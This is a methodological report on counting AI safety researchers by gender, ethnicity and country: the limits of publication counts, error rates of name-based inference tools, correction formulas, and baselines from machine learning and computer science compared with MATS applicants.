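The American total of 11,829 is a count of articles and doesn't measure how many Americans wrote them. A professor whose name is on 40 safety papers adds 40 to the count, and so do 40 students with one paper each. Senior people who supervise large groups influence such a count the most, although most authors in Roytburg and Miller's conference collection had only one relevant paper.

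Counting researchers from their papers requires deciding which names belong to the same person. The Observatory acknowledges that its database can split one author's work between different versions of a name. Merging two people who share a name is especially likely for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, because names with different characters can look identical. Splitting inflates the number of researchers and merging reduces it, so the errors could affect countries differently. Guessing gender from names adds further error.

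Affiliations also don't show nationality. In the Observatory's example, a professor born and raised in Chicago moves from Texas to Tokyo, and her new papers count for Japan while her old ones still count for the United States. The Observatory hasn't always kept to this distinction. Its first post on safety research referred to "American authors", as did Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, and the Almanac's tables still mention missing information about "author nationality". The second post correctly refers to authors from American organizations.

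Counts of researchers by country of affiliation can differ greatly from counts by country of origin. About a third of EA Survey respondents living in Britain came from another country, and any papers they published from British universities would count as British. An analyst using affiliations to count safety researchers from India would miss those who had left for California and include foreigners working in Bangalore.

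Even the country where a researcher works can be recorded incorrectly. The Observatory takes an organization's country from the Research Organization Registry when possible. If its software matches a researcher in a company's Zurich office to the American parent, the paper counts for the United States. The Observatory's *Documentation* for a related tool, the Country Activity Tracker, says that some publications have no country and others may have the wrong one.

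A large part of AI safety work never enters these databases. Researchers often post results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, and never write them up as papers. Companies also publish some safety work only in their own reports or posts. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's dangers and how they tested it. Someone who spends the whole year testing models for a system card could have no publications in the data. So could a government employee whose findings are secret, or a researcher whose experiments failed.

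These omissions probably affect some groups more than others. Independent researchers may have no institution that rewards formal publication, while university researchers need papers to advance. A database limited to journals and conferences would then make the field look more academic than it is. Adding forum posts would help, but it would also bring in people who write under pseudonyms and list no employer.

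Some people have tried to build broader collections. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database whose creator was still working on a better way to include forums and blogs. For an older collection, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the creators asked safety organizations for their output and followed references in review articles. They included a paper if, roughly, it would not have existed without someone's concern for the safety of transformative AI (TAI). One of them thought that some papers by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks might fail that test, despite their quality, because other motives could have produced them. This collection could include work that the Observatory misses. But its creators found papers largely through known organizations, so, like a survey sent to those organizations' staff, it tends to miss people who work elsewhere.

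## Inferring gender and ethnicity from names

Analysts who have people's names but not their self-reported demographics can use *name-based inference*, which assigns each person a probable gender or ethnicity. This avoids the problem of survey nonresponse, but the tools make far more mistakes for some groups than for others.

### From first names to a share of women

Most gender tools use a reference table that records how many women and how many men have each first name. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of the Leslies in the table are women, the tool gives each new Leslie a 77% chance of being a woman.

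The analyst then chooses a threshold. At 50%, every Leslie counts as a woman, which is wrong for 23% of them. At 95%, the Leslies join the unclassified, who already include authors who publish under their initials and anyone whose name isn't in the table. *Voices of Her* (2023) applied a 95% threshold to 78,066 AI researchers and left half of them unclassified.

Analysts often calculate the share of women from the classified names alone, which assumes that the unclassified people have the same gender mix. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) checked this assumption for authors with more than 100 papers at 25 leading institutions. Women were 15% of the authors with a label and 16% of the 238 unlabeled authors whom the researchers looked up by hand. This supports the assumption, but it might not hold for younger authors or a different mix of nationalities.

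Another option is to skip the labels and add up the probabilities, so that 100 Leslies count as 77 women and 23 men. Lockhart and colleagues recommend this for group totals, but it works only if the Leslies in the field have the same gender split as those in the table. If the table is half women, the field is 20% women, and first names have no effect on who enters the field, a Leslie in the field has only a 46% chance of being a woman. Counting each one as 0.77 women would then overstate the share of women.

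A name's usual gender can also vary by country. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Some tools use the surname to distinguish such cases, and others let the analyst specify a country. A researcher's affiliation is a poor source for that country, because entering "United States" for an Italian man named Andrea who works in California would make the tool more likely to classify him as a woman.

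### From surnames to an ethnicity

The US Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of people with each common surname. Its 2010 list has 162,253 surnames and covers more than 90% of the population, according to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021). The first three rows below come from that list.

| Surname | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
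|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | 0.6% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 4.8% |
| Washington | 0.3% | 91.6% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Lee | 43.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Lee, in an invented neighborhood that is 60% Black | 30.6% | 57.1% | 0.4% | 11.8% |

The last row uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard American method, which combines the surname with the place where someone lives:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

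Here P(place | group) is the fraction of the group's national population that lives in the place. The invented neighborhood is 5% Asian, 60% Black, 5% Hispanic and 30% White. Black people are 12.4% of the national population in the surname data, so they are almost five times as common in the neighborhood as in the country. As a result, a Lee who lives there is more likely to be Black than to belong to any other group. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each group.

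BISG is a poor fit for AI safety. It needs home addresses, but staff pages give at most the city of someone's office. It also needs surname tables, which rarely exist outside the United States. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, 2026) proposes replacing the tables with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate. That could extend the method to more countries, but an analyst would still need to check the results against self-reported ethnicity in each country.

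Other tools learn from spelling. Ethnicolr, for example, uses a neural network to relate the characters in a name to race, so it can label a name that is in no table. These classifiers depend heavily on the names they learned from. One of them, rethnicity, labeled 74% of a sample of North Carolina voters correctly but only 56% of a sample of political scientists from many countries, in tests by Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*

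Some tools guess a person's country of origin instead. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* found that the tool recognized most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names, few Tanzanian ones, and hardly any from Latin America. It presumably classifies Latin American names as Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for Brazilian safety researchers would miss most of them.

### Error rates for gender

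*Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) tested five tools on names from scientific publications. Earlier researchers had looked up the people behind 7,076 names and found a gender for 5,779 of them. The tool with the fewest wrong labels, gender-guesser, mislabeled 2.6% of the names it classified but left 20% unclassified. Gender API mislabeled 5.0% and left 3% unclassified.

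Those lookups relied on pronouns, titles and photographs, so the test measured agreement with other people's judgments. The researchers also rechecked the names that every tool got wrong and changed 46 labels, but they didn't recheck the names that every tool got right. This could only make the tools seem more accurate, though 46 labels are less than 1% of the total.

*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested the tools against a better standard, the gender that 11,999 marathon finishers had reported themselves. The table gives the percentage of people whom each tool mislabeled or left unclassified in the two studies. The 2018 columns group people by the apparent origin of their names, and the 2026 columns group them by nationality.

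| Tool | European, 2018 | Asian, 2018 | European, 2026 | Asian, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 2.8% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 18.6% |
| genderize.io | 5.1% | 32.8% | 2.4% | 17.3% |
| NamSor | 2.7% | 34.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% |

Every tool did much worse on Asian names in both studies. Error rates for Chinese runners were between 23% and 28%. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's labels with at least 90% confidence, the share of labels that were wrong fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. But about 21% of the runners no longer had a label, and Asian runners were especially likely to be among them.

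Lockhart and colleagues also had self-reports from 19,924 survey respondents, out of nearly 140,000 authors they emailed in sociology, economics and communication. The most popular tool, genderize.io, mislabeled 4.6% of the people it labeled, and its error rate was 3.5 times as high for women as for men. It mislabeled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was wrong for all 139 nonbinary scholars because its only labels are "male" and "female".

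Genderize.io mislabeled women more often than men in both studies with self-reported gender, but mislabeled men more often in the 2018 test. An analyst therefore can't assume that the tool will understate the share of women in AI safety.

### Chinese names in the Latin alphabet

Chinese characters often indicate gender, but their romanized spellings mostly don't. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two people, one with a masculine name and one with a feminine name, who both appear as "Zhang, Wei" in an English database. Romanization removes the characters that distinguish the names, along with the tones. More data or a better algorithm can't recover that information from the spelling alone.

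Pipal and colleagues tested several tools on 10,000 romanized Chinese given names, using records of about 30 million company shareholders to determine the gender mix of each name. They deliberately included many ambiguous names. Always choosing the more common gender would be right for only about 80% of people, averaged over these names. Genderize.io labeled 79% of the names and chose the more common gender for 70% of those. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled only 28% of the names but got 88% of those right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 8% and got 85% of those right. Haiku and Genderize.io were equally accurate on the names they both labeled, so Haiku's higher score came from skipping hard names.

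Some of the error for Chinese runners in the marathon study may simply come from name order. Where the results gave the full name on one line, as in Shanghai, Sebo and colleagues treated the first word as the given name. Chinese names normally put the family name first, so unless the researchers had already reversed the order, the tools were often guessing gender from a family name.

Leaving out Chinese names that a tool can't classify can make the remaining sample unrepresentative. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 authors have Chinese names and that women are 30% of those 300 and 20% of the other 700, or 23% overall. A tool that classifies 20% of the Chinese names and 95% of the others would give a share of about 21%, even if it never mislabeled anyone, because people with Chinese names would make up only 8% of the classified authors. If women were less common among authors with Chinese names than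 among the others, the tool would overstate the share of women.

This could matter a lot for AI safety papers. Chinese organizations contribute to about 12% of the safety articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data, and many authors in other countries also have Chinese names. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found that about half of the names from mainland China, Taiwan and South Korea were hard to classify from the given name.

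### Error rates for race, and language models

Tools that infer gender from names have trouble with Asian names. Tools that infer race handle those names fairly well and make the most errors with Black Americans. Lockhart and colleagues counted a race label as correct if it matched any category that a scholar had chosen. Even by this lenient standard, the best tool misclassified more than half of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars, compared with less than 10% of White and Asian scholars.

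Thresholds make this worse. Many Black and White Americans share surnames, partly because of slavery, so few Black Americans have a surname whose bearers are at least 90% Black. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a 90% threshold to US authors, every version of the method severely undercounted Black authors. They recommend splitting each author across all the categories, so that an author named Lee would count as 0.44 of an Asian person, 0.17 of a Black person, and so on.

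Using fractions avoids the threshold but still assumes that authors named Lee resemble all Americans named Lee. Kozlowski and colleagues estimate that 24.5% of US authors are Asian, compared with 5% of the population. If that is right, and if surnames are otherwise unrelated to becoming an author, a Lee on a scientific paper has about an 83% chance of being Asian, compared with 44% for all Americans named Lee. The fractions would then undercount Asian authors. Kozlowski and colleagues had no self-reports from authors, so they could not measure the size of this error.

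Language models might solve much of this because they were trained on names from all over the world. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that they beat BISG on voter files. The result also held for two states that never post their files publicly, so the models hadn't simply memorized the data.

Pipal and colleagues found a smaller advantage for language models when they compared them with older tools on about 18,000 North Carolina voters who had reported one of four racial categories. Haiku was right for 89% of the voters it labeled, the highest score of any tool, but it labeled only half of all the voters. When the researchers kept only the half of the labels that pyethnicity, an older tool, was most confident about, 94% were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled far more voters than Haiku but was slightly less accurate overall than BISG with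 detailed location data. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Missing labels can distort a group's share. In the full sample of about 20,000 voters, 25% were Black, but Haiku's labels implied 9.7%, mainly because it left three-quarters of Black voters unlabeled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Some of the missing labels were refusals to classify someone by race, and one wording of the request produced refusals for 99% of names. Rewording a prompt could therefore change the apparent makeup of a field.

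Inferring race also makes differences between groups look smaller. Assigning every voter to their most likely racial category understated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, because each inferred group contained people from the other. A study that used this method to test whether Black safety researchers hold fewer senior posts than White ones would probably understate any gap or miss it.

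### Correcting for known errors

If the tool's error rates are known, an analyst can correct the share of women. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of women whom the tool labels as women, and *specificity* is the fraction of men whom it labels as men. The observed share of women contains the women labeled correctly and the men labeled wrongly:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

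Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a tool labels 15% of authors as women, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share of women is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. These rates are realistic, since Gender API's were about 0.88 and 0.95 among the marathon runners it classified.

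The table shows how the result changes when the assumed error rates do. The observed share is 15% in every row.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 12.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 13.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 11.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 14.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.93 | 10.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 6.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0% |

Specificity matters much more than sensitivity because most people in the data are men, and even a small error rate among them means many are counted as women. If specificity were below 0.85, the formula would give a negative share of women.

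A small validation study doesn't estimate specificity precisely enough to correct the measured share of women. If an analyst checks 100 men and the tool mislabels five of them as women, the 95% Wilson interval for specificity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a measured share of 15%, the corrected share could be from 5% to 16%, before accounting for sampling error in the 15%.

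Borrowing error rates from a published study is risky too. If Genderize.io labels 15% of a sample as women, correcting for its error rates among marathon runners lowers that share to about 10%. Correcting for its error rates among the social scientists, where it mislabeled roughly 7% of women and 2% of men, lowers it only to about 14%. Neither group closely resembles AI safety researchers.

The correction is weakest for Chinese names. With the error rates that Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese scholars, sensitivity is 0.57 and specificity is 0.87, so the formula divides by 0.44, which more than doubles any error in the observed share. The mistakes can also cancel out. If 23% of a group of Chinese scholars were women, the tool would mislabel about equal numbers of women and men, and the overall share would be about right even though one person in five had the wrong label.

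An analyst should therefore correct people with Chinese names separately from others and then combine the results. The formula covers only people with a label, so unclassified people need separate treatment. If women are more likely than men to have an unclassifiable name, the correction won't give the right share of women among everyone, even when sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

### The ethical dispute

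Critics object that these tools erase nonbinary people and others who aren't men or women, who made up about 5% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. Lockhart and colleagues also argue that labeling people without asking denies them a say in their identity, especially those who chose an androgynous name or initials to avoid being labeled.

Racial labels are a further problem because most of the tools, like the EA Survey's ethnicity question, use American categories, and "African American" poorly describes a Kenyan researcher in Nairobi. The categories can be awkward even within the United States. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) applied five race tools to computer science faculty, and the researchers had to match the tools' categories to the study's by hand.

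Defenders reply that analysts can estimate totals without labeling any individual, and can report the uncertainty. Santamaría and Mihaljević agree that asking people is better but call automated methods "unavoidable" for large studies of historical data. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* makes a similar case about large publication databases, where surveys are impractical and employers' records are neither public nor reliably linked to papers.

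Santamaría and Mihaljević seem to have become more skeptical since 2018. Lockhart and colleagues quote a 2019 paper the two wrote with others, which concluded that gender-inclusive studies of publications are possible "only when no names or photographs are used as proxies for gender". Lockhart and colleagues accept some uses. For example, a researcher studying whether journal editors treat authors with East Asian names differently needs to measure what a name suggests to a reader.

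The reply about uncertainty works only if at least some people are asked how they identify. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody can put reasonable bounds on the error in a new setting without self-reports, and that results without them "should not be taken seriously". This standard is strict, but the difference between 10% and 14% for the same tool supports it.

The argument that there is no alternative to inferring gender and ethnicity from names is much weaker for AI safety than for historical records. The field is young, most of its members are alive and can be asked by email, and it had only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Reporting only totals also protects people less in such a small field, since a count of Black women at a ten-person nonprofit may refer to one identifiable person.

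### AI safety authors and staff

No known study infers the gender or ethnicity of AI safety authors or staff from their names, though one may exist. The closest known work, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. This result describes what safety researchers write about and gives no information about their own race.

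*Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025) is a closer precedent for a staff study. It examined organizations on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer members' gender from their names and any stated location, allowing "Unknown" as an answer. The researchers checked Gemini's answers against labels they had assigned by hand, partly from profile photos, so the check could miss errors that Gemini and the researchers both made.

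A sound study of AI safety would have to state whose definition of the field it used, which tool and version it ran, what information the tool received, and what threshold it applied. It should report the number of unclassified people by country and type of name, as well as overall. It would also need self-reports from a random sample of the same people to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for Chinese and other names, and an interval that reflects uncertainty in those rates. For ethnicity, it should use categories that make sense in each country or limit itself to the United States.

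Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points would require a validation sample of about 460 men, equivalent to more than a third of the 2025 headcount. An analyst who could get that many staff to answer a survey would do better to use their answers directly. Name-based inference makes more sense for the thousands of people who have written at least one safety paper, since a survey of a few hundred could help correct the labels for the rest.

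Training programs already have data that could help test how accurately tools infer gender from names. MATS has 3,435 completed applications that state a gender, and presumably almost all give a name. It could run those names through a tool and publish only the error rates by gender and broad region. Applicants may differ from established researchers, but they are a much closer match than marathon runners or sociologists.

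## Comparison figures from machine learning and computer science

A *baseline* is a figure for a wider workforce, such as machine learning, that analysts compare with the figure for AI safety. If 25% of the people in a safety program are women, a baseline helps show whether the program attracts unusually few women or recruits from a field with few women.

There are many baselines for women's share of AI, and recent figures range from 11% of first authors at a Brazilian AI conference to 37% of Europeans with some knowledge of AI. Both can be right, because degree holders, doctoral students, conference authors, company researchers and people who list AI skills online are different groups. An analyst who chooses a baseline after seeing the AI safety figure can support almost any conclusion about how AI safety compares.

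### Students and graduates

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is the main record of computing doctorates in North America. University departments answer it from their records, so it doesn't depend on whether women and men are equally willing to fill in a form. Of the 226 departments and schools invited, 141 (62%) responded. The response rate was up from 50% a year earlier because the association invited 88 fewer departments and schools. The number that responded fell by 16.

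The table uses the 2025 counts from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. The first two rows cover computer science, computer engineering and information programs together, and the other rows cover computer science only.

| Stage | Gender known | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral applications | 40,453 | 23.8% |
| Offers of a doctoral place | 5,187 | 26.4% |
| New doctoral students | 2,472 | 24.0% |
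| All doctoral students | 15,399 | 25.0% |
| Doctorates awarded | 1,757 | 23.6% |

Women's share hardly changes from application to graduation. It varies much more by subject, from 21% of doctoral students in computer engineering to 52% in information programs. The first two rows probably count some people several times, because each department reports its own applications and offers. The departments made nearly 6,000 offers but enrolled 3,140 new students.

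The ethnicity figures are easy to misread because the departments give ethnicity only for residents. White residents earned 16% of all computer science doctorates, but they were 58% of the residents whose ethnicity was known. Another 31% of those residents were Asian, 5% Hispanic and 3% Black. The 2024 EA Survey's figure of 75% White is far above the 16% but only moderately above the 58%. Even the second comparison is imperfect, because the survey's sample is worldwide and the 58% covers only North American residents. The Computing Research Association mistakenly writes that 41% of the doctorates went to residents with known ethnicity, while its table gives 28%.

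Federal records show a higher share of women among graduates. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual report from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), women earned 27% of US bachelor's degrees, 36% of master's degrees and 31% of doctorates in AI software fields in 2024. Few universities use the official code for AI degrees, so the report uses a White House list of relevant subjects, which includes computational and applied mathematics. The list covers about 6,000 doctorates, three times as many as the Taulbee departments awarded in computer science. The wider range of subjects is probably the main reason women's share is seven points higher. Students from outside the United States earned 55% of these doctorates and 67% of the master's degrees.

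### Authors and conference attendees

Stanford HAI also reports on "AI authors and inventors", whom the company Zeki Data identifies from research papers, data repositories and new models. Women are 27.7% of this group in the United States, 27.4% in the United Kingdom, 28.0% in India, 21.8% in Germany and 17.5% in Japan. In almost every country covered, the ratio of men to women has stayed flat since 2010. The data don't cover China. Papers and repositories rarely record gender, so Zeki must have inferred much of it.

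In Brazil, 19.8% of Zeki's authors and inventors are women. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of the country's main conference on intelligent systems, found that women were 10.6% of first authors in 2025. A language model guessed each author's gender from the given name. With 15 women among 141 classifiable authors, the 95% Wilson interval is 7% to 17%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with Zeki's figure. But a single year of a small conference is a poor baseline, since the share was 21.8% in 2023 and 13.9% over all eleven editions.

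Worldwide figures for authors tend to be older. *Voices of Her*, first released in 2023, put women at around 18% of AI scholars. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) had to rely on two older sources for researchers in language technology. A 2020 study estimated that 29% of authors were women, and the latest membership statistics from the field's main association, dated 2017, put women at 24% of members.

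Conferences could provide more recent figures, since they register everyone who attends. NeurIPS (2020) reported that 22.7% of registrants and 12.8% of speakers were women. The latest fact sheets, from NeurIPS (2025) and ICML (2026), cover attendance and papers but not gender. If ICML did report gender, a change in the share of women might mostly reflect who could get to Korea, because the conference moved from Vancouver to Seoul in 2026 and its attendance rose from just over 8,000 to almost 23,000.

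### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of AI researchers, run from University College London, that they think is the largest of its kind. No list of AI researchers existed, so they collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories on arXiv, the preprint server. The papers had 165,226 distinct authors. In June 2024, the team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors, sending two reminders and offering no payment.

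The survey reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and the 4,260 responses analyzed came from 4.3% of those invited.

Of these respondents, 81% were men and 18% were women, while 50 people were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Because the sample is large, the sampling error in the women's share is only about one percentage point. A difference in response rates between men and women could cause a much larger error. If women were two-thirds as likely as men to appear in the data, the true share would be about 25%, and if they were one and a half times as likely, it would be about 13%. The researchers have the names of everyone they invited, so they could use them to check roughly whether women responded less often.

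About 71% of respondents had a PhD, and 77% worked at universities or research organizations. Only 23% worked in industry or government, although O'Donovan and colleagues had chosen the preprint server partly because company researchers use it.

Among the 3,765 people who named the country where they worked, 25% were in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom, 8% in China and 29% in the European Union. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 714 people, or 19%, most of them in China or India. The paper reports 17% because it divides by the whole sample, including people who didn't name a country. The questionnaire was only in English, and the invited researchers had all published in English, so China's true share is probably higher.

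AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers about the future of AI, ran a similarly large survey in 2023 that mainly asked for forecasts. Its 2,778 respondents had contributed to major conferences and journals. O'Donovan and colleagues, who object to treating researchers as if they could see the future, describe the survey without giving a breakdown by gender or country that would serve as a baseline.

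### From AI skills to AI research

People who work with AI in companies rarely appear in author lists. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European policy institute Interface, identified 1.6 million AI professionals among 616 million people in Revelio Labs' database of professional profiles. A language model sorted them into three tiers. The table gives the average share of women in the EU countries studied, as of September 2025.

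| Tier | Who is in it | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People in other roles who know something about AI | 36.7% |
| 1 | Software and data professionals | 24.9% |
| 2 | AI researchers and engineers working on deep learning | 20.9% |

The model agreed with human judgment on 80 of 100 test profiles. If most of its mistakes put people in a neighboring tier, the tiers would look more alike than they are, and the true decline would be steeper. Interface inferred gender from first names, assigning whichever gender had a probability above 50%.

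Country figures also depend on the tier. In Germany, women make up 28.9% of tier 0 but 19.3% of tier 2, and Zeki's figure of 21.8% falls between the two. Interface reports that the tier 2 share fell from 21.4% in April 2024 but cautions that changes this small are early signals rather than trends.

None of these sources gives separate figures for research staff at AI companies, the natural comparison for a safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI. Tier 2 comes closest, but it also includes engineers who do work such as adding image recognition to shopping apps.

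LinkedIn's figures on AI talent, some of which the OECD publishes, depend heavily on self-described AI skills, an even looser standard. Interface notes that the number of LinkedIn members in the United Arab Emirates adding AI skills to their profiles grew 80-fold between 2016 and 2025. Some of these people learned new skills, but many presumably just started mentioning AI. A wider definition brings the baseline closer to the general white-collar workforce, where women are much more common than in AI research.

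### Baselines for place

Country baselines differ between sources even more than gender baselines do. The first row below is calculated from the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart of authors and inventors.

| Group | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zeki's AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 42% | Not covered |
| Respondents to the University College London survey, 2024 | 25% | 8% |
| AI articles in the Research Almanac, 2019–2024 | 14% | 25% |
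| AI publications in OpenAlex, 2024 | 7% | 18% |

The OpenAlex figures, also from Stanford HAI, are low partly because 39% of the publications have no known country. Among publications with a known country, the US share is 12% and China's is 29%.

The Research Almanac attributes 21% of AI safety articles to American organizations. The best baseline is its figure for all AI articles, 14%, because both figures come from the same database and counting rules. The American share of safety articles is therefore one and a half times the American share of AI articles generally. It would be three times as large as the baseline if the OpenAlex figure were used, and only half as large if Zeki's were used.

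The most selective venues have a different geography again. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined the affiliations on every paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and concluded that the hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the research. Comparing these affiliations with those on safety papers at the same conference would avoid mixing leading research with the much larger volume of ordinary publications.

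**PATHWISE**, a map from Georgetown University, shows AI and cybersecurity jobs in every US state and metropolitan area, which analysts can compare with the location of safety staff. It combines job advertisements and worker profiles from January 2025 to April 2026 with federal records of degrees from 2024. In June 2026 it narrowed its definition of AI work to people who help develop AI systems. By that definition, AI accounts for less than 1% of US employment, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*. The earlier version counted whole occupations, so an apparent fall in a city's AI workforce between the two versions could be due entirely to the change in definition.

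The Emerging Technology Observatory applies the national share of AI advertisements in each occupation to that occupation's workers in every region. At the 52% share for data scientists, the estimate for any city with 10,000 of them is 5,200 AI workers, whether they train language models or forecast insurance claims. If the true share is higher in the Bay Area, PATHWISE understates how concentrated AI development is there. The clustering of safety staff in the Bay Area would then look more unusual than it is.

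Interface classifies individual profiles instead, so it can pick up local differences. It counts 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants in San Francisco and 2.81 in Seattle.

PATHWISE's education figures are a poor baseline for AI degrees. The Emerging Technology Observatory chose six subjects that employers often ask for in AI job advertisements. One is general business administration, so a large business school can make a region look like a center of AI training. PATHWISE has no data on gender or ethnicity.

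Interface uses the country of a person's university degree as a stand-in for origin, so these figures show where AI workers trained, not where they come from. In Germany, 49.8% of AI workers trained in the country. In the United States, 19.0% trained in India and 7.7% in China. The stand-in is more reliable for degrees from the United States, where foreigners are about 4% of undergraduates, than for degrees from Britain, where they are 18%.

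The shares reported for a single date are more believable than the changes between dates. Interface reports that the China-trained share of the US AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025, and suggests that more Chinese researchers are going home. If none had left, the workforce would have had to grow by 38% in 17 months for their share to fall that far. Many departures combined with rapid growth could explain the drop, but so could a change in whose profiles Revelio collects or how the model classifies them.

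The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that the number of AI researchers arriving in the United States has fallen by around 89% since 2017, an even larger change. This figure counts only new arrivals, so people from abroad could still be very common in the workforce.

### A matched comparison

Among AI safety figures, the share of women among MATS applicants has the closest available comparison figure in machine learning and computer science. For the cohort that began in winter 2026, 29.3% of the 700 applicants with a recorded gender were women. A suitable baseline would cover people at the same career stage and in the same countries, with gender recorded in the same way.

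Doctoral applicants are a reasonable match for MATS applicants in career stage. Both groups want to start research training, although a doctorate is a much longer commitment than the 12-week MATS fellowship, and some MATS applicants already have a doctorate.

The Taulbee figures cover American and Canadian universities, while MATS draws applicants from an unknown mix of countries. Three-quarters of the doctoral applications with a known gender came from international students, which should make this difference less important. Women submitted 23.7% of international applications and 24.0% of domestic ones, so changing the balance between the two would hardly affect women's overall share. A pool with many more Europeans might still differ.

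Gender comes from application records in both cases, so there is no error from guessing it from names. Both sets of percentages exclude people with no recorded gender and include non-binary applicants in the total. The dates also match, since the doctoral applicants hoped to start in the 2025–26 academic year.

The baseline is therefore 23.8% women, and the share among MATS applicants is between five and six points higher. The next table shows how this gap changes with other baselines. A positive gap means women are more common among MATS applicants than in the baseline.

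| Baseline | Women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS speakers, 2020 | 12.8% | +17 |
| University College London survey, 2024 | 18% | +11 |
| EU researchers and engineers (tier 2), 2025 | 20.9% | +8 |
| **Doctoral applications, US and Canada** | **23.8%** | **+6** |
| US authors and inventors, 2025 | 27.7% | +2 |
| US doctorates in AI software fields, 2024 | 31% | −2 |
| US master's degrees in AI software fields, 2024 | 36% | −7 |
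| EU residents with AI knowledge (tier 0), 2025 | 36.7% | −7 |

MATS can look good or bad at attracting women depending on the comparison. Women are more than twice as common among its applicants as among NeurIPS speakers, but it attracts fewer women than an American master's program in AI. Neither comparison shows whether MATS attracts more or fewer women than similar programs.

The matched gap is too large for chance to explain easily, because the 95% Wilson interval for MATS runs from 26% to 33%. Missing answers are a bigger concern, because MATS has no gender for 596 of the winter cohort's 1,296 completed applications. If women were about 17% of those 596 applicants, they would be 23.8% of all applicants and the gap would disappear. The Taulbee data are missing gender for 14% of applications.

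The subjects also differ. MATS accepts people who want to work on AI governance, which attracts more women than most technical topics, while few computer science departments offer anything similar. An analyst with MATS's records could limit the comparison to applicants to its empirical track. The doctoral figures also count applications rather than applicants. If men apply to more departments than women do, women make up more than 23.8% of doctoral applicants, and the true gap is smaller.

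Women probably make up a somewhat higher share of MATS applicants than of doctoral applicants, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. Using the newest MATS cohort, from summer 2026, would widen the gap to nearly eight percentage points, but that comparison should wait until doctoral figures for the same year are available.

### Applicants and senior authors

Comparing a program's applicants with senior authors is common and tends to flatter the program. Senior authors entered their field many years ago, and some of their peers have since left. If women were rarer among entrants then, or have left at higher rates since, they will be rarer among senior authors than among today's applicants in every part of computer science. A program would therefore seem to have made progress even if the share of women among its applicants only matched the share among doctoral applicants.

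Figures from a single event or industry show the size of this effect. At NeurIPS in 2020, women's share of registrants was ten percentage points higher than their share of speakers. Interface's *AI's Missing Link* (2024) found that women were 22% of AI professionals worldwide but less than 14% of senior executives. Both figures are a few years old, but the pattern is common enough that any comparison across career stages should allow for it.

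*Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) found that 21.7% of 15,337 papers from three language-technology conferences had a woman as last author. The last author is often the senior researcher who led the group. Because this figure is a share of papers, it understates women's share of senior researchers if senior men publish more papers than senior women do.

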